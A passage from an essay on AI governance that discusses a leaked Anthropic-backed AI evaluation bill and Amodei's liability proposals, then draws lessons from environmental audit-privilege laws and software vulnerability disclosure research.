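Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals it had advocated since June, but in some respects the bill was weaker than Amodei's essay. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

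To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does credit the bill with good rules on company security and with covering automated AI research.

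Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by saying that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

The draft seems designed to protect Anthropic from the government more than from evaluators. Having a court decide is one way to prevent the political favoritism Amodei had warned about, and the administration had already used export controls against two Anthropic models that June. This is a fear of consequences, but of what officials might do more than of lawsuits or bad press. The draft also fits poorly with a strong fear of misuse, because a company worried about dangerous testers would want the government to screen them. However, Anthropic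 may have assumed that each company would choose and vet its own evaluators.

In November, Amodei (2026) published a new proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would require embedded evaluators by law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its passages on state law and liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei now wanted any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. This position is hard to reconcile with the October draft. He also wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

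Amodei favors liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care. A company preoccupied with lawsuits should instead ask for a rule that passing an outside test counts as a defense. Under the rule Amodei favors, a long record of outside testing would help Anthropic defend itself, and rivals without one would find it harder to defend themselves.

### Environmental audits that courts couldn't see

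Some American states have tried legally protecting companies that look for their own failures. Many manufacturers audit their factories for breaches of pollution law, and in the early 1990s they complained that regulators and plaintiffs could use the audit reports against them. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993, and about two dozen states had similar laws by the end of the decade. Some laws kept audit reports out of court, some waived penalties for violations that a company found, reported and fixed, and some did both.

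The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed keeping audits secret. Its own policy, which began in 1995, reduced penalties for companies that disclosed and corrected their violations but did not make their audit reports privileged. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

Lower penalties prompted the many disclosures in those figures, but few were about serious pollution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the agency found through its usual enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, often a failure to file or keep records.

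The state laws don't seem to have increased auditing much either. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference in auditing between states with and without these laws. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied manufacturers in Michigan, which protected audits by law. They found factories with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, and that auditing had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

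Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that companies were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

The earlier liability example may explain why protection achieved so little. A product has a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost the company $50 million in damages, or $150 million if plaintiffs can prove that the company knew about it. Not testing therefore costs $10 million on average. The table shows what the company does under three rules for the test report, first for a flaw that costs $30 million to fix and then for one that costs $80 million.

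| Rule for the report | $30m repair | $80m repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs can use it | Tests and fixes | Doesn't test |
| Always secret | Tests and fixes | Loses nothing by testing, but doesn't fix |
| Secret only if the company fixes the flaw | Tests and fixes | Doesn't test |

Under every rule, the company tests for the flaw that is cheap to fix, because testing and repair cost it an average of $6 million. It never fixes the expensive flaw. If the report is always secret, the company would rather pay $50 million in damages than $80 million for a repair. If the report is secret only when the company makes the repair, testing for that flaw costs an average of $16 million, the same as with no protection. The example leaves out harm that happened before the repair, and protection could still help with that.

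Two differences between AI and pollution make the comparison less certain. A factory manager can look up the legal limit for a chemical, but companies and evaluators often disagree about whether a model's behavior is dangerous. Regulators could also inspect factories unannounced, which gave owners a reason to report violations before inspectors found them, while AI companies in the United States face no routine inspections like these.

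Privilege would also conflict with one purpose of independent evaluation, which is to inform the public. A narrower law might protect an evaluator's notes and staff interviews while still letting courts use the published conclusions. Employees could then speak more freely, and the company would remain accountable for the findings. If a company still turned down evaluators, fear of what its staff might say would no longer be a good explanation.

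### Software flaws and the attackers who read about them

Software makers long argued, as some AI companies do now, that publishing flaws helps attackers. The CERT Coordination Center, founded in 1988 after a worm spread across the early internet, reported flaws to software makers privately. Many researchers thought the companies ignored private reports, and in 1993 the Bugtraq mailing list gave them a place to publish full details. In 2001, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing such details "information anarchy" and said published attack methods had helped people write destructive worms.

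CERT had adopted a compromise the year before. It gave software makers 45 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not they had.

Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to measure how publishing a flaw affected repairs. Once a flaw was public, the company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 1% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, it would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of a fix, compared with about 27 days if publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones.

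But the software makers were partly right that publication can help attackers. In a 2006 study of attack data, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly over time, which means secrecy doesn't keep customers safe indefinitely. Attacks jumped when a company released a fix, presumably because attackers could study it to learn what was wrong, then go after customers who hadn't installed it. When the flaw was already public, a fix reduced the number of attacks.

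Software makers also had a financial reason to prefer secrecy. Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 companies and found that a company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $6 billion. The fall was larger when the flaw was severe or the company had no fix ready. A software maker that warned about attackers may have been sincere, but it was also protecting its share price, and outsiders couldn't tell from its public statements which mattered more.

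The law was slow to protect security researchers. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop Michael Lynn from spreading details of a flaw in its routers after he had presented it at a conference. American copyright officials approved an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers with hacking. By then many companies were already paying outside researchers to find flaws, so the legal changes mostly confirmed existing practice.

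In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for people testing AI models for bias and other harms. It concluded that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption from copyright law wouldn't change.

The software evidence applies best to flaws that a company can fix quickly, such as a gap in the filters around a model. The EU Code's limit of 30 working days is about six weeks, close to CERT's 45 days. The evidence applies less well to jailbreaks that require retraining the model or that work on several companies' models, and least well to models that people have already downloaded.

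The old argument that publishing flaws helps attackers hardly applies to findings about how a company runs itself, such as staff ignoring safety alerts. But publishing these findings could still pressure the company to fix its problems faster, as publishing security flaws did with software companies.
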